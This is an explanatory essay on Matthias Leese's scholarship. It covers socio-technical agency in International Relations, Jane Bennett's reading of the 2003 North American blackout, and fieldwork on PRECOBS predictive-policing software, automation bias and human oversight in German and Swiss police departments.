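# Matthias Leese on human and machine agency in security work

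## What does Leese mean by agency, and which views does the account reject?

Matthias Leese is a political scientist who studies how police forces, border agencies and militaries work with digital technology. An earlier University of Zurich profile lists a doctorate in international relations at Tübingen and a post at ETH Zurich. Leese now directs the University of Zurich's *Digital Public Governance* research area. Leese's main books are *Criminal Futures*, written with Simon Egbert, on how police use data analysis to forecast crime, and *Technology and Agency in International Relations*, a collection that Marijn Hoijtink and Leese (2019) edited. In 2021 Leese won a European Research Council grant to study the quality of the data that European police and border authorities share, according to the University of Zurich.

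Throughout this work, Leese asks what brings about a search, an arrest or a refusal at a border when people and machines both have a part in it. He credits the arrangement of people, data, software and organisations, rather than the person who decided or the technology alone. Leese and Hoijtink make the theoretical case for this answer in *How (not) to talk about technology*, the opening chapter of the 2019 collection. The chapter addresses International Relations (IR), the academic discipline that studies politics among states and other international actors. It borrows heavily from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how technology and society shape each other, often by observing people at work.

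Leese and Hoijtink argue that most autonomous weapons, counterterrorism software and "smart" surveillance cameras rely on human input, although much of the public debate assumes that they could act without it. A team on the ground operates and supervises a military drone. Analysts have to build counterterrorism software, maintain it and feed it with data every day. Security officers still have to check a surveillance alert and act on it. Leese and Hoijtink therefore speak of socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations, rules, data and machines produce an effect together.

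Machines do not act alone, but software can do things its operator cannot, such as extracting a pattern from millions of database entries. Leese and Hoijtink conclude that researchers need a concept of agency, the capacity to produce effects in the world, that includes the machine's contribution. In their view, two habits of thought have kept IR from developing one.

### Technology as a given

One view the account rejects is technological determinism, which treats technology as a given force or tool that changes society from outside. Leese and Hoijtink follow the international relations scholar Daniel McCarthy in dividing it into two forms.

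Instrumentalism holds that technology is a neutral tool. People control it fully, and its meaning comes from the purposes they use it for. Realists, who see world politics as a contest for power among states with no authority above them, have mostly written about technology in this way. For them, a missile with a longer range adds to the power of the state that owns it. William Ogburn established this approach in *Technology and International Relations* (1949), where he argued that Britain's early acquisition of steam power helped make it the leading power of the nineteenth century and eased the work of its diplomats.

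Essentialism, by contrast, holds that technology has a direction of its own and drives history. Leese and Hoijtink's example is a 1973 article by Kenneth Dahlberg on the "technological ethic" of the West, which combined scientific rationalisation, exploitative control over nature, the search for perfection, ever narrower specialisation and new forms of mobility. Dahlberg thought that this ethic influenced the behaviour of most actors in international relations and even how scholars understood the subject. Some essentialists expect innovation to overcome social and economic limits, while Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner thought faith in it more dangerous than liberating.

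Instrumentalism counts as a form of determinism, even though it places tools under full human control, because it shares with essentialism the assumption that technology is already finished when people encounter it. An instrumentalist has no reason to ask why a missile has the range it has, who wanted it, what its designers took a target to be, or what its crews do with it. An essentialist has no reason to ask either, because the missile is just one more step in a predetermined course of development. Leese and Hoijtink describe what these views omit as a life cycle that runs from research and design through use and maintenance to replacement. IR scholars have mostly begun their study once the machine is in service. Georgios Glouftsios's chapter in the same collection illustrates what they miss. The Visa Information System, a large database for managing the European Union's borders, took shape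 over several years of feasibility studies, political negotiation and repeated drafting, and choices from those years remain in the system that border officials now use.

The charge of determinism does not fit all of IR equally well, and Leese and Hoijtink's own survey includes exceptions. James Rosenau, a liberal who wrote about globalisation, held that the microelectronic revolution would not have transformed world politics if ordinary adults had remained unskilled and detached from global affairs. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist, held that material resources matter to human action only through the shared knowledge around them. Neither is a determinist in any strong sense. Even Dahlberg's ethic is a set of values embedded in Western politics, so it is hardly an outside force. Across the schools, though, few IR scholars examined the technology itself or asked how politics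 had become part of it, so a weaker complaint does hold.

### From what an actor has to what interaction produces

The other habit is to assume that agents are human or made up of humans. Most parties to IR's long dispute over the "agent-structure problem" took this for granted. They argued over whether the choices of people and states explain international politics or whether the social order around them fixes those choices in advance. Wendt, who brought the problem into IR in 1987, set a demanding standard for agency. According to *Rethinking agency in International Relations* (Braun, Schindler and Wille 2018), an agent in Wendt's sense has some theoretical understanding of its own activities, can monitor and adapt its behaviour, and makes decisions. A power line meets none of these conditions. States are a harder case, which Wendt later dealt with by asserting that "states are people too".

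Leese and Hoijtink take their alternative from Patrick Thaddeus Jackson and Daniel Nexon, whose article *Relations before States* (1999) distinguishes theories that begin with entities from theories that begin with processes. Theorists of the first kind start with a state that already has interests and ask what it does. Theorists of the second kind start with dealings such as treaties, taxes and border patrols, and ask how these add up to something that can act as a unit. Jackson and Nexon thought both approaches could be fruitful, and recommended the second above all for questions about change.

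Leese and Hoijtink argue that agency arises through action and is not a property an actor already has: "agency does not precede action, but action constitutes agency." Video surveillance is one of their recurring examples. Software can analyse many camera feeds at once, which no guard can do, but it cannot stop anybody, as a guard can. The capacity to pick one person out of a crowd and stop that person within a minute exists only while camera, software, guard and standing orders work together. If the guard ignores the alerts, that capacity is lost, even though no component has changed.

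Leese and Hoijtink draw three consequences from this. First, IR can borrow from STS and neighbouring fields, which already study interaction in this way. Second, the work has to be empirical, because nobody can know in advance what a given interaction will produce. Braun and colleagues likewise recommend starting with a broad notion of agency as the "capacity to act" and using cases to make it more specific. Third, non-human things are no longer excluded by definition from having agency.

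Jackson and Nexon wrote about states and other political actors. Their theory does not exclude machines, but that is not enough to show that machines belong in it. Leese and Hoijtink look for a further argument in STS and in new materialism, a family of theories that treat non-human things as contributing to action rather than as passive matter.

Leese and Hoijtink write that technologies are political agents only in the sense that "they have effects on political action", which does not require consciousness, volition or free will. They admit that this claim "may seem a banal" one. They do not want a general theory of technology and agency, and they think one is "hardly possible" because interactions between people and machines differ too much from one setting to the next.

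### What the borrowed theories add

Actor-network theory supplies the term "actant", which Bruno Latour proposed for any element that contributes to a social effect, whether or not it intends anything. The theory's proponents explain such effects by networks of people, organisations and objects. Latour's reason for the term was methodological, since a researcher who decides in advance that only intentional humans act will never find out what a door closer or a list contributes. Philipp Olbrich's chapter in the 2019 collection applies this approach to satellite images of North Korea. The images affect what outsiders can know about human rights abuses there. They pass as neutral evidence, but they also reinforce the picture of a pariah state, which leaves less room for dialogue.

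Sheila Jasanoff's idea of co-production adds that scientific knowledge and technology shape the social order and that the social order also shapes them. Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn applies it to blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Commentators first presented blockchain as a threat to established financial institutions, but those institutions later absorbed it. In the process, the technology gave its users power and legitimacy, and the users altered the technology. An essentialist account would include only the first of these effects, and an instrumentalist account only the second.

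Configuration, a term from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, is narrower and probably the most useful of these terms for research on security work. It means a specific way of joining humans and machines and dividing tasks between them. A researcher who uses it has to say which tasks went to the software, which stayed with the operator, and who decided this. Leese's chapter in the collection applies the term to weapons systems and the demand for human control over them.

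New materialism goes furthest, because its proponents revise the idea of matter itself. Diana Coole and Samantha Frost describe matter as "active, self-creative, productive, unpredictable", and reject the old division between thinking subjects and inert stuff. One can accept everything in the last three paragraphs without accepting this. For example, one can say that a database affects a border check without holding any view about the vitality of matter. Leese and Hoijtink group the approaches together as resources for a common purpose, which is reasonable in an introduction, but accepting one does not require accepting the others. Even relational theorists disagree over basics, as Jackson and Nexon acknowledge in *Reclaiming the social*. Some explain outcomes by the positions that actors occupy, others by the processes that link them.

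### The blackout of August 2003

Leese and Hoijtink take an illustration of non-human agency from the political theorist Jane Bennett. On 14 August 2003, the electricity grid failed across much of the north-eastern and midwestern United States and the Canadian province of Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, in some places for four days. In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), Bennett treats the grid as an "assemblage", a loose working combination of people and things, and describes the failure in some technical detail.

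In alternating current, voltage and current rise and fall in waves. When the waves coincide, they deliver active power, which lights lamps. Electric motors, such as those in refrigerators and air conditioners, also need reactive power, which occurs when the waves are out of step. Reactive power doesn't turn the motors, but without it the voltage across the system drops. It dissipates over distance, so power plants need to generate it close to where people use it. In 1992 the American government separated the production of electricity from its distribution, and long-distance trading grew. Heavily loaded lines consume more reactive power, and the grid ran short of it because plants had no financial reason to supply it, since every unit reduced the power they could sell, and the transmission companies could not compel them.

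On the day itself, several generators in Ohio and Michigan went offline for unrelated reasons, and current shifted to other lines. A brush fire burnt one line, and others touched trees. The remaining lines took on more load than they could carry, and power plants disconnected automatically to protect their equipment, which increased the strain on the rest. Twenty generators along Lake Erie went offline in one minute. Power that had been flowing along the lake's southern shore reversed and looped through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan. By the end, more than a hundred plants had shut down, including twenty-two nuclear reactors.

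Leese and Hoijtink retell the blackout as a cascade that unfolded "almost without human interferences", in which one explicitly non-human thing led to another. Bennett's version gives people a larger part. A few lines before the passage they quote, she counts "human decisions and omissions" among the ingredients of the cascade. Her list of contributors includes understaffed power plants, energy companies that took profits from the grid without maintaining it, consumers, and the federal regulator. Her version supports Leese and Hoijtink's thesis better than their own summary does, because they set out to show that people and things produce effects jointly, and an account of the blackout that leaves people out is close to the essentialist one.

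Those who investigated the failure explained it differently. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* traced the start of the blackout to "deficiencies in specific practices, equipment, and human decisions", beginning with inadequate awareness of the situation at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the trouble started. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, was blunter. It denied that the causes were "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree against a line, and attributed the blackout to what individuals and organisations did or failed to do. It said that blaming the tree "serves no useful purpose", because someone was responsible for trimming it.

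NERC was looking for causes that somebody could correct, so it was almost bound to find people and organisations. Its verdict does not refute Bennett's description of the physics, but it shows that a complete list of everything that made a difference is not yet the kind of explanation people usually want after a disaster. The media theorist Sean Cubitt (2010), in *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, objected that Bennett's reading lets FirstEnergy off. This objection is a little too strong, because although Bennett declines to assign the most punitive form of moral responsibility to the company's directors, she still wants to trace the sources of harm, including selfish intentions and energy policy.

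### Does an effect make an agent?

Set out as an argument, the use that Leese and Hoijtink make of the blackout comes to something like this:

1. The lines, the trees and the fire each affected the course of the blackout.
2. Whatever affects the course of an event has agency.
3. Therefore the lines, the trees and the fire had agency.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The argument depends on the second, which is a definition, so no fact about the grid can support it. A critic who thinks that agents must be able to form intentions can accept every detail of the cascade and still reject the conclusion. Latour complains that the narrow definition of agency decides the question before anyone has investigated it, but the wide definition does so too.

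Bennett asks why she should speak of "agency" when she could say, more modestly, that things participate in effects. She answers that the stronger word better counters the human habit of understating what people share with animals, artefacts and natural forces. That may be a good reason to choose the word, but it is not evidence that trees are agents. She adds that nobody really knows how human agency works, so nobody can be sure that things work differently. But this ignorance is no more reason to think that things work as humans do than to think that they don't. She also uses stronger language than her facts support. Electricity, she writes, sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". Her example is a shipment of power from the Pacific Northwest to Utah, of which 33 per cent flows through southern California and 30 per cent through Arizona. Such exact percentages describe a physical regularity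 that an engineer can calculate in advance.

Leese and Hoijtink require much less for agency than Bennett does. They quote the Oxford Dictionary's definition, "action or intervention producing a particular effect", and adopt the sociologist Edwin Sayes's notion of agency "decoupled from criteria of intentionality, subjectivity, and free-will". The conclusion about the grid follows easily on these terms, but it means only that trees and lines made a difference.

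The weak definition is useful because researchers can study what surveillance software contributes to an arrest without first settling whether software could have a mind. They can also notice contributions that a search for decision-makers would miss, such as a database field with too few options or an alarm that failed to sound. The failed alarm processor that NERC mentions would have been a better example than the brush fire. Control room operators depend on alarms to know the state of their grid, so when the alarms stop working, what the operators can do changes at once, even though nobody has made a decision.

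Defining agency as having an effect also has drawbacks. By that definition, Ogburn's steam engines had agency, and the essentialists gave technology more of it than anyone. The definition alone therefore does not separate Leese and Hoijtink from the determinists they criticise. They differ in their relational claim, that effects come out of interaction and that politics shapes the machine before the machine affects politics. Yet they do not keep to this claim throughout the chapter. They reject the idea that agency is an attribute of someone or something, but also call for study of how technologies "have, and exercise, agency", which describes it as an attribute. Colin Wight, whom Braun and colleagues quote, complained that attributions of agency in IR can change "within the space of a sentence", and his complaint partly applies here.

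The weak definition also blurs differences between contributors. According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy's reliability operator was worried about low voltage at 13:13 on the day of the blackout and asked for more reactive power. The operator noticed a problem, understood roughly what it meant and tried to change the outcome, which is close to what Wendt required of an agent. The tree did none of this, but under the weak definition both count as agents because both had an effect. Bennett herself allows that different materials have different powers, and that humans can form intentions and reflect on what they do.

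Jackson and Nexon offered a way to describe such differences by dividing agency into several aspects, which need not be the same for every agent. One could then say that the line carried the current, that the alarm system was supposed to inform, and that the operator judged and asked for help, without deciding which of these counts as an agent. Leese and Hoijtink do not divide agency this way in their introduction. They leave that to case studies, where a researcher can observe what happens when an alert comes in and whether the officer who receives it is able to disregard it.

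## What did fieldwork with police show about people and prediction software?

Leese and Simon Egbert, a sociologist at the Technical University of Berlin, studied such situations in police departments between 2016 and 2019. The departments were trying out predictive policing, which uses data to estimate where and when crime is likely, or who may commit it. Egbert and Leese's *Criminal Futures* (2021) presents this research, which covered seven German and four Swiss departments. The two had started separately and met at a workshop in Freiburg in March 2017, where they found that they had read much of the same theory and even interviewed some of the same officers and developers.

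Egbert and Leese conducted 62 interviews, wrote 40 field protocols and collected 378 documents, from user manuals to parliamentary debates. Most interviewees were police officers, from crime analysts to patrol crews, and the rest included people who designed and programmed the software. The research depended on the departments' consent, and the book could not cite some of the documents because they were for internal use. Budgets, organisation and software varied between departments, and Egbert and Leese do not formally compare them. They shadowed analysts at their desks but relied mainly on officers' accounts of what patrols did, so their evidence is stronger on analysts' work than on patrols.

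### An advertisement and a back office

Egbert and Leese open with a 2012 IBM commercial. A man is on his way to rob a convenience store. A police officer, alerted by the equipment in his patrol car, gets there first and waits outside with a cup of coffee. He raises the cup, and the would-be robber turns round and leaves.

On a Monday morning in the summer of 2016, an officer in the back office of a Swiss police station loaded the weekend's burglaries into a laptop and ran a program called PRECOBS, which marked areas where it estimated a raised risk for the next 72 hours. The officer checked the data behind each alert and dropped one because the break-in looked like the result of relationship trouble. He wrote a short memo for each of the others and sent it on. Patrols would then give those areas extra attention, though they might never see a burglar.

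This contrast mixes two differences. The first is that IBM's software follows a person while PRECOBS marks a place, which has little to do with hype because these are different kinds of forecast. The second is the amount of work involved, and this is the basis of the case against hype. In the commercial, the officer only has to look at a screen, while in the station several groups of people have to produce, check, pass on and act on a forecast. Egbert and Leese found little "Big Data" or artificial intelligence in this work.

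Interviews with police officers are better evidence of hype than a commercial. One officer said the project started because a state interior minister had announced the software during an election campaign. Another recalled an order to begin the following week. Journalists brought a crystal ball to film at one department and would not drop the idea when officers explained that they used mathematical formulas. The publicity rushed departments into either buying the one German-language product on the market or starting to develop their own without proper preparation.

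### How PRECOBS arrives at an alert

That product was PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), from the German company IfmPt. By the book's count, six of the eleven departments used it. That count leaves out Baden-Württemberg, although a later chapter describes a trial there. PRECOBS mainly forecasts home burglaries and relies on near-repeat theory, which holds that after one burglary, another is more likely nearby and soon. The reasoning is that a professional burglar who has scouted a neighbourhood and found it profitable will use that knowledge to strike again before the police can react, and then move on.

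Setting up the software begins with a simulation on past burglaries, which identifies neighbourhoods where burglaries have often come in series. A new burglary in one of these neighbourhoods can then set off an alert. The software uses only a few facts about the burglary: the time, the method, what was taken, the type of housing, and the address with its map coordinates. It compares these with lists of "trigger" and "anti-trigger" criteria. A quietly drilled window and missing jewellery count as triggers because they suggest a professional. A smashed window, which makes noise, and a stolen television, which is hard to carry away, suggest an amateur and count against an alert.

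PRECOBS uses fixed rules and does not learn from new cases. One developer told Egbert and Leese that any capable police officer could do the same analysis, but that a machine doesn't get tired. The main gain was speed, since earlier forecasts had often come too late to be useful. PRECOBS predicts only repeats of burglaries already on file, so it cannot warn of the first in a series. It also depends heavily on the assumption that professional burglars work in typically professional ways, so it would classify break-ins by a gang that smashed its way through a whole street as the work of amateurs.

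### From the burgled flat to the patrol car

A forecast has to pass through several groups with different jobs before it can prevent anything. Egbert and Leese call this a chain of translation. Translation, a term they take from STS, means making one group's output usable by the next.

The software's data come first from the officers who record the burglary. They may not yet know when the burglar came or what is missing, and they have to fit the event into a category. The category of theft in a flat also includes a man breaking open his brother's piggy bank. Colleagues correct and complete the file over the following hours or days, but a burglary series may be over by then. Departments therefore have to choose between analysing doubtful data early and waiting for better data. Most ran the software about once a day.

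When the software produces an alert, an operator checks it. The screen shows missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta, and the operator looks for whatever else is known about the case. One operator described a flat that had stood empty for four weeks, where somebody may have broken in to sleep. In another case only a PlayStation was missing, which suggested a quarrel between partners or something to do with drugs. Others mentioned a television that someone had fetched back after a break-up, and bicycles taken from a basement. In all these cases the operators saw no risk of a further burglary and would discard the alert before it left the back office. Some departments accepted about half of their alerts and others up to 80 per cent.

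PRECOBS could have run without this check, but the departments chose to require it. In *Security as Socio‐Technical Practice*, Leese (2021) examines the same gap between what such software can technically do and how police use it day to day. A study of the program alone would have missed the discarded alerts.

Several officers explained the gap by saying that software cannot grasp the story behind a crime. Their examples show only that this software had too little information, which does not establish a limit on machines in general. The operator knew that the flat was empty, but the software had no field for it. A program with access to tenancy records might have discarded the same alert. The system was also easy to check, because operators could read the grounds for an alert off a coloured screen. Operators whose systems give no such grounds are in a much worse position. Egbert and Leese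 themselves call place-based forecasting a rather low-level case of algorithmic analysis, and their fieldwork ended before the current generation of AI.

If the operator accepts the alert, the next step is a one-page memo consisting mostly of a map, with the period of validity, some details of the original burglary and sometimes a recommendation, such as patrols in uniform at dusk. The software draws a circle with a radius of 400 metres around the burgled address, which operators often replace with an area that follows streets or railway lines. They have to keep their readers in mind. When one map included a river and a sluice gate, the patrol officers answered, "Great, now we have to police fish." Some departments removed the coloured squares showing how often burglars had struck before, because patrols went to the red squares and neglected the rest.

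A planning unit then decides whether it has officers to spare, and a supervisor at the local station gives the patrol an even simpler map at the start of the shift. Patrol officers said that in a risk area they drove more slowly, wound down the window, turned down the radio, or got out and walked for 15 minutes. Most did not think their work had fundamentally changed.

By this stage the patrol cannot tell from the map how good the data were or how confident the operator felt. Following Latour, Egbert and Leese argue that each new version makes the forecast sound more certain, until a statement that there might or might not be a higher likelihood of crime turns into "there will be crime here". Their own interviews count against the strong form of this claim, because they suggest that officers can doubt a forecast even when the map shows no doubt. One patrol officer told them that, in case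 of doubt, "PRECOBS has a lower priority" than orders from the control room. Another interviewee complained of colleagues who put the handout in a back pocket and forgot it, which they would be unlikely to do if they were certain of a burglary.

The departments also could not find out how often this happened, because police unions and data protection law prevented them from tracking patrol cars. Managers instead had to persuade their officers, using information events and what one manager called internal public relations.

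In *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) report similar findings from British police organisations that were designing and testing prediction software. Many officers knew about errors and biases in the input data and were sceptical of the forecasts, and a few were reluctant to use them. Sandhu and Fussey conclude that researchers should look less at the mathematical accuracy of predictions and more at what makes officers defer to them. Because they worked separately and in another country, their result makes it less likely that the German and Swiss findings are peculiar to PRECOBS or to the departments that gave Egbert and Leese access.

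### More alerts than patrols

Police set some alerts aside because too many were active at once, regardless of the burglary behind them. An alert usually stays active for five to seven days, and each day's analysis can add new ones before the old ones expire. One analyst who had faced twenty active alerts, with no criteria for choosing among them, picked some at random and postponed the rest.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that the software produces three new alerts a day and that each lasts seven days. There are three active alerts on the first day, six on the second and 21 on the seventh. From then on, three expire each day as three arrive, so the total stays at 21. In general:

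active alerts = new alerts per day × days each alert lasts

Three alerts a day, each active for seven days, add up to 21 areas at a time. If a patrol is to spend half an hour a day in each area, that takes ten and a half hours of patrol time every day. The total falls to 14 areas if an operator rejects one alert in three, or to 15 if each alert lasts five days instead of seven.

Operators could also reduce the number by changing the criteria. One described making them stricter when there were too many alerts and looser when there was little activity. According to Egbert and Leese, only experienced analysts dared to do this, since burglars might strike in an area that the new settings had suppressed. The number of risk areas on a map therefore depends partly on how many patrols are free, and nobody can tell from the map alone whether a week was quiet or the settings were strict.

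Software companies, politicians and police managers had promised that prediction would let the police "do more with less". Egbert and Leese reply that it more often makes them "do more with more", a point they take from a German book chapter that Leese published in 2020. The software finds patterns that an analyst would have missed or had no time to look for, and each one requires patrol time. Most departments had no separate units for these patrols. One analyst said that between Thursday and Saturday, crews at busy stations near a city centre drove from a traffic accident to a burglary and on to a robbery. The analyst concluded that the forecasts would have no effect without additional officers.

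How far "more with more" holds depends on the software's settings. A department could choose criteria that produce no more alerts than its existing patrol hours can cover. The software would then redistribute work, much as the vendors promised, although somebody would still have to decide which risks to leave out. The phrase fairly describes overstretched departments that didn't limit their alerts, but the software need not have that effect everywhere.

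Egbert and Leese also write that there might now be risk where there would have been none without the algorithm. As they acknowledge, finding a pattern does not increase the number of burglaries, so the claim cannot be literally true. But the software does help create an obligation to respond to patterns that would previously have gone unnoticed. Once an alert is on the screen, someone has to act on it or justify not doing so. This obligation also depends on an operator who sees the alert and an organisation that might later ask why no patrol went there. This is agency in the sense Leese and Hoijtink gave the word, and in this case one can say fairly exactly what the software, the operator and the organisation each contributed.

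The software also changed analysts' jobs. They used to search the data themselves, but now they mostly checked what the program had found. Departments disagreed on who should do this. In principle, a layperson could run the program and compare the result with the data, but making sense of an odd burglary takes experience. Most departments looked for officers with some background in analysis, and those using PRECOBS sent them on a two-day course run by IfmPt.

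Patrol officers had difficulty getting recognition for preventing burglaries. One senior officer gave the example of a three-hour patrol on a Friday night. A crew that stops cars on a main road may come back with three confiscated driving licences, while a crew that drives around a residential area comes back with nothing to show, even if it has kept burglars away. This problem is older than PRECOBS, but the software made it worse, because a fall in burglaries tended to count as the algorithm's success rather than the officers'.

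### Did the forecasts prevent burglaries?

Egbert and Leese devote their eighth chapter to whether prediction software reduces crime and find no definite answer. They cite a trial by George Mohler and colleagues (2015), in which patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime more than patrols without one, and an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, by Priscillia Hunt and colleagues (2014), which found no such benefit. An evaluation of PRECOBS in Baden-Württemberg found hints of an effect but made no causal claim. Evaluations of the tools that North Rhine-Westphalia and Lower Saxony had developed themselves, SKALA and PreMAP, could not establish an effect statistically.

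Several departments cited their own figures, which showed burglary falling by between 10 and 40 per cent. But burglary had also been falling since about 2014 or 2015 in areas without the software. One senior officer was content with the decline and said that "what exactly caused it did not even matter", though the cause does matter when deciding whether to keep paying for the program.

Part of the trouble is that success and failure can look alike, since nothing happens in the risk area whether a patrol frightened a burglar away or the alert was wrong. Arrests are hardly easier to interpret. An officer described a case in which a neighbour hears noises and calls the police while an alert is active. A patrol arrives in time, but it would have come without the alert, perhaps half a minute later.

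The closest thing to a test of the software happened by accident in the autumn of 2015, when one city moved the officers who usually patrolled its risk areas to help with the arrival of refugees. The software kept producing alerts, and according to a senior officer, the predicted burglaries all took place. Egbert and Leese treat this as anecdotal at best. Even if the officer remembered correctly, the episode would mainly suggest that patrols deter burglars. To show that the software sent patrols to the right places, researchers would also need to know what happened in the places it had not marked.

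They consider causal proof almost unattainable, because neighbourhoods differ, several measures run at once, and withholding protection from some residents for an experiment would be wrong. This seems too pessimistic. The analyst with twenty alerts was already leaving some areas without extra patrols, and choosing them more or less at random. A department in that position could draw lots among the alerts it accepts, keep a record, and later compare the areas that received patrols with those that did not. Nobody would lose protection that the department had been able to give. It might take years to record enough burglaries, and patrols in one area might affect the next, but these are ordinary difficulties of field research.

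Instead, the departments mostly changed how they defined success. Only one of the six criteria used to evaluate SKALA concerned burglary numbers and the share of cases solved. Others covered whether the software had calculated and displayed its estimates and whether departments had built them into daily operations. Egbert and Leese have some sympathy with this, since they consider it a real achievement for a police organisation to carry an alert from the data to the street. It may well be one, but the chain of translation can work as intended even if the warnings don't prevent any crime.

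After their trials, all the departments decided to continue with predictive policing in principle, but not always with PRECOBS. Baden-Württemberg gave it up in 2019. Burglary had fallen so far that nobody could judge the quality of the forecasts, and arrests in the risk areas had not risen. The Zurich cantonal police stopped the same year because the program was hard to fit into their computer systems, needed many past cases and covered only burglary. Both said they had rejected only the product, not the method.

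What the eleven departments use today is less clear. In November 2026, the North Rhine-Westphalia police awarded Celonis a contract for data-analysis software called DAR II (Olav, 2026, *Polizei NRW vergibt Datenanalyse-Software an Celonis*). The software is to run on the police's own computers, and the cost and timetable are still open. The award does not show whether SKALA still produces burglary forecasts there.

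## What does the account imply for human control of automated systems?

Every department that Egbert and Leese studied had decided to have an operator check the alerts. "You could have it fully automated, but we chose not to," one interviewee told them. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop, because the automated process stops until a person approves the next step. A human *on* the loop only supervises, and the process continues unless they step in.

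In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese trace the choice to keep people involved largely to the police's own data. Officers did not trust an algorithm to make sense of incomplete burglary files, and they wanted somebody to add the missing context. The police also have to be able to justify sending patrols to one neighbourhood rather than another, especially where biased data could lead to discrimination. Better records might one day remove the worries about data and context, but the police would still have to justify their patrols, so accountability is the reason most likely to remain as the software improves.

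### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had been asking for decades which tasks to hand over to machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became common, the levels are roughly these:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
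4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if a person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

PRECOBS worked at about level four or five, since it proposed alerts and an operator had to accept them. A department could have chosen level six instead, with each alert going out after ten minutes unless the operator objected. Suppose the telephone rings and the operator forgets a doubtful alert. The alert stays in the back office at level five but reaches the patrol at level six. The software and the operator are the same in both cases, which illustrates Leese and Hoijtink's point that agency depends on interaction.

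Assessing how much control people have over an automated system requires looking at each task separately, because a single number cannot describe the whole system. PRECOBS automatically compared burglaries with its trigger criteria, but a person made the decision about the alert.

### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Egbert and Leese review studies which found that operators of highly automated systems tend to lose both their awareness of what is going on and the skills they would need to take over, so they are least prepared when the system fails. Before these studies, researchers on human-computer interaction had long favoured as much automation as possible, because they expected it to free people for more useful work. Police analysts who check alerts instead of searching the data themselves might also lose awareness and skills, though the fieldwork did not measure their skills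 over time.

Operators may also develop automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, even against their own judgement. Some police departments rejected half their alerts, so the police operators did not approve everything, but a high rejection rate does not show that the rejections were right.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 alerts point to a real risk and the other 20 are false. A department that accepts them all is right 80 times. An operator who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 16 correct alerts and 4 false ones, and so be right 68 times (64 correct alerts accepted and 4 false ones rejected). If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the human check is better than no check only when more than half of the rejections are correct.

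Departments could have looked into this by recording whether a burglary followed each rejected alert, since no extra patrol would have been there to prevent it.

### Helping operators to disagree

Operators were allowed to reject alerts, but some did not dare to. They might have to explain themselves if a burglary followed a rejection, so several thought it safer to accept even a doubtful alert. The official documentation also limited rejection to cases where operators knew something that clearly contradicted the alert, such as an arrest not yet entered in the database. Many of their doubts were much vaguer, and operators described them as "gut feelings", which are difficult to defend against a calculation.

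Departments tried to make it easier for operators to disagree with the system. Senior officers assured them that they could trust their own judgement. One department introduced a four-eyes rule, which required operators to explain each decision to a colleague before it took effect, and another discussed alerts every morning. A third supplied a checklist covering whether the burglar had entered a living area or only a basement, how recent the break-in was, whether it could have been an inside job, and whether anyone had seen the offender or the police had already made an arrest.

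These measures gave operators more power over the software without changing it. The checklist is limited, though, because it only helps with reasons that somebody has already written down, and a programmer could build many of those into the program. That leaves the operator with hunches that the checklist doesn't cover, and talking to a colleague is a better way to test those.

Hunches also need testing because some are prejudices. Patrol officers openly told Egbert and Leese that they regarded people from Eastern Europe as potential burglars by default, although there was no evidence that Eastern Europeans committed a disproportionate share of burglaries. An operator with the same belief would make the forecasts worse, even though a human would be in the loop.

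In *Keeping the machine in check*, Leese argues that human oversight and similar safeguards also help police and politicians present prediction software as morally legitimate. A human in the loop can therefore reassure the public even if the operator has little influence. One way to judge how much influence operators have is to ask what happens to those who reject an alert and turn out to be wrong.

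### Opaque systems and the choice of software

PRECOBS operators could at least see the grounds for an alert on their screens. Leese wrote about the opposite case in *The New Profiling* (2014), an article about algorithms and the failure of safeguards against discrimination in the European Union. Egbert and Leese return to its argument that software may search so much data, or calculate in such complex ways, that its users cannot retrace how it reached a result. The users then cannot say what is wrong with the result, and it gains authority because they cannot challenge it.

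In *Algorithm* (2025), Leese extends the point to self-learning systems, which even their programmers may not be able to retrace. A police force that does not know how a forecast was produced cannot properly account for acting on it. Leese contrasts this with traditional decisions, where people could explain their motives and reasoning. This overstates how well people can explain their decisions, since many operators fell back on gut feelings. A safer claim is that a court can question an officer, compare the answers with the file and hold the officer to them.

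Opacity can also lead police to reject software instead of deferring to it, and it put several German and Swiss departments off commercial products altogether. Vendors treat their source code as a trade secret, so even a skilled analyst may not be able to find out how a product works. Of the twelve departments Leese's research covered by 2022, six had built their own tools from the start, and four of the six that had begun with commercial software later dropped it. Officers did not want to hand crime data to a company, and they wanted to be able to explain their methods to patrols, courts and the public. Leese discusses these concerns as matters of digital sovereignty, meaning a public authority's control over the data and technology it depends on.

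Whoever writes the alert criteria has a different kind of control from the operator, who can stop an alert but doesn't determine which alerts can appear. A newer version of PRECOBS has an early warning function that needs no action from an operator at the time, because analysts set the thresholds beforehand. Researchers who watched only the operator's desk would miss the most important decision, which is how the criteria are set.

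Software built in-house can still be hard to understand. North Rhine-Westphalia's own tool, SKALA, uses machine learning, which can be harder to follow than the fixed rules of PRECOBS. Not every police force wanted independence, either. Police in Hesse have used hessenDATA, which runs on a platform from the American company Palantir, since 2018, and one senior analyst told Egbert and Leese that it was exactly what the police needed.

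### From advice to law

Egbert and Leese end their book with seven recommendations:

- Police should treat data as a partial account of the world.
- Analytical tools should remain transparent and comprehensible, whether a company or the police developed them.
- Departments should rule out full automation.
- People should make all decisions, with a firm right to override the software.
- Memos and maps should present risk as a possibility and not as evidence.
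- Patrol officers should know that a forecast can change how they treat the people they meet.
- Forecasting should supplement long-term work on the causes of crime, not replace it.

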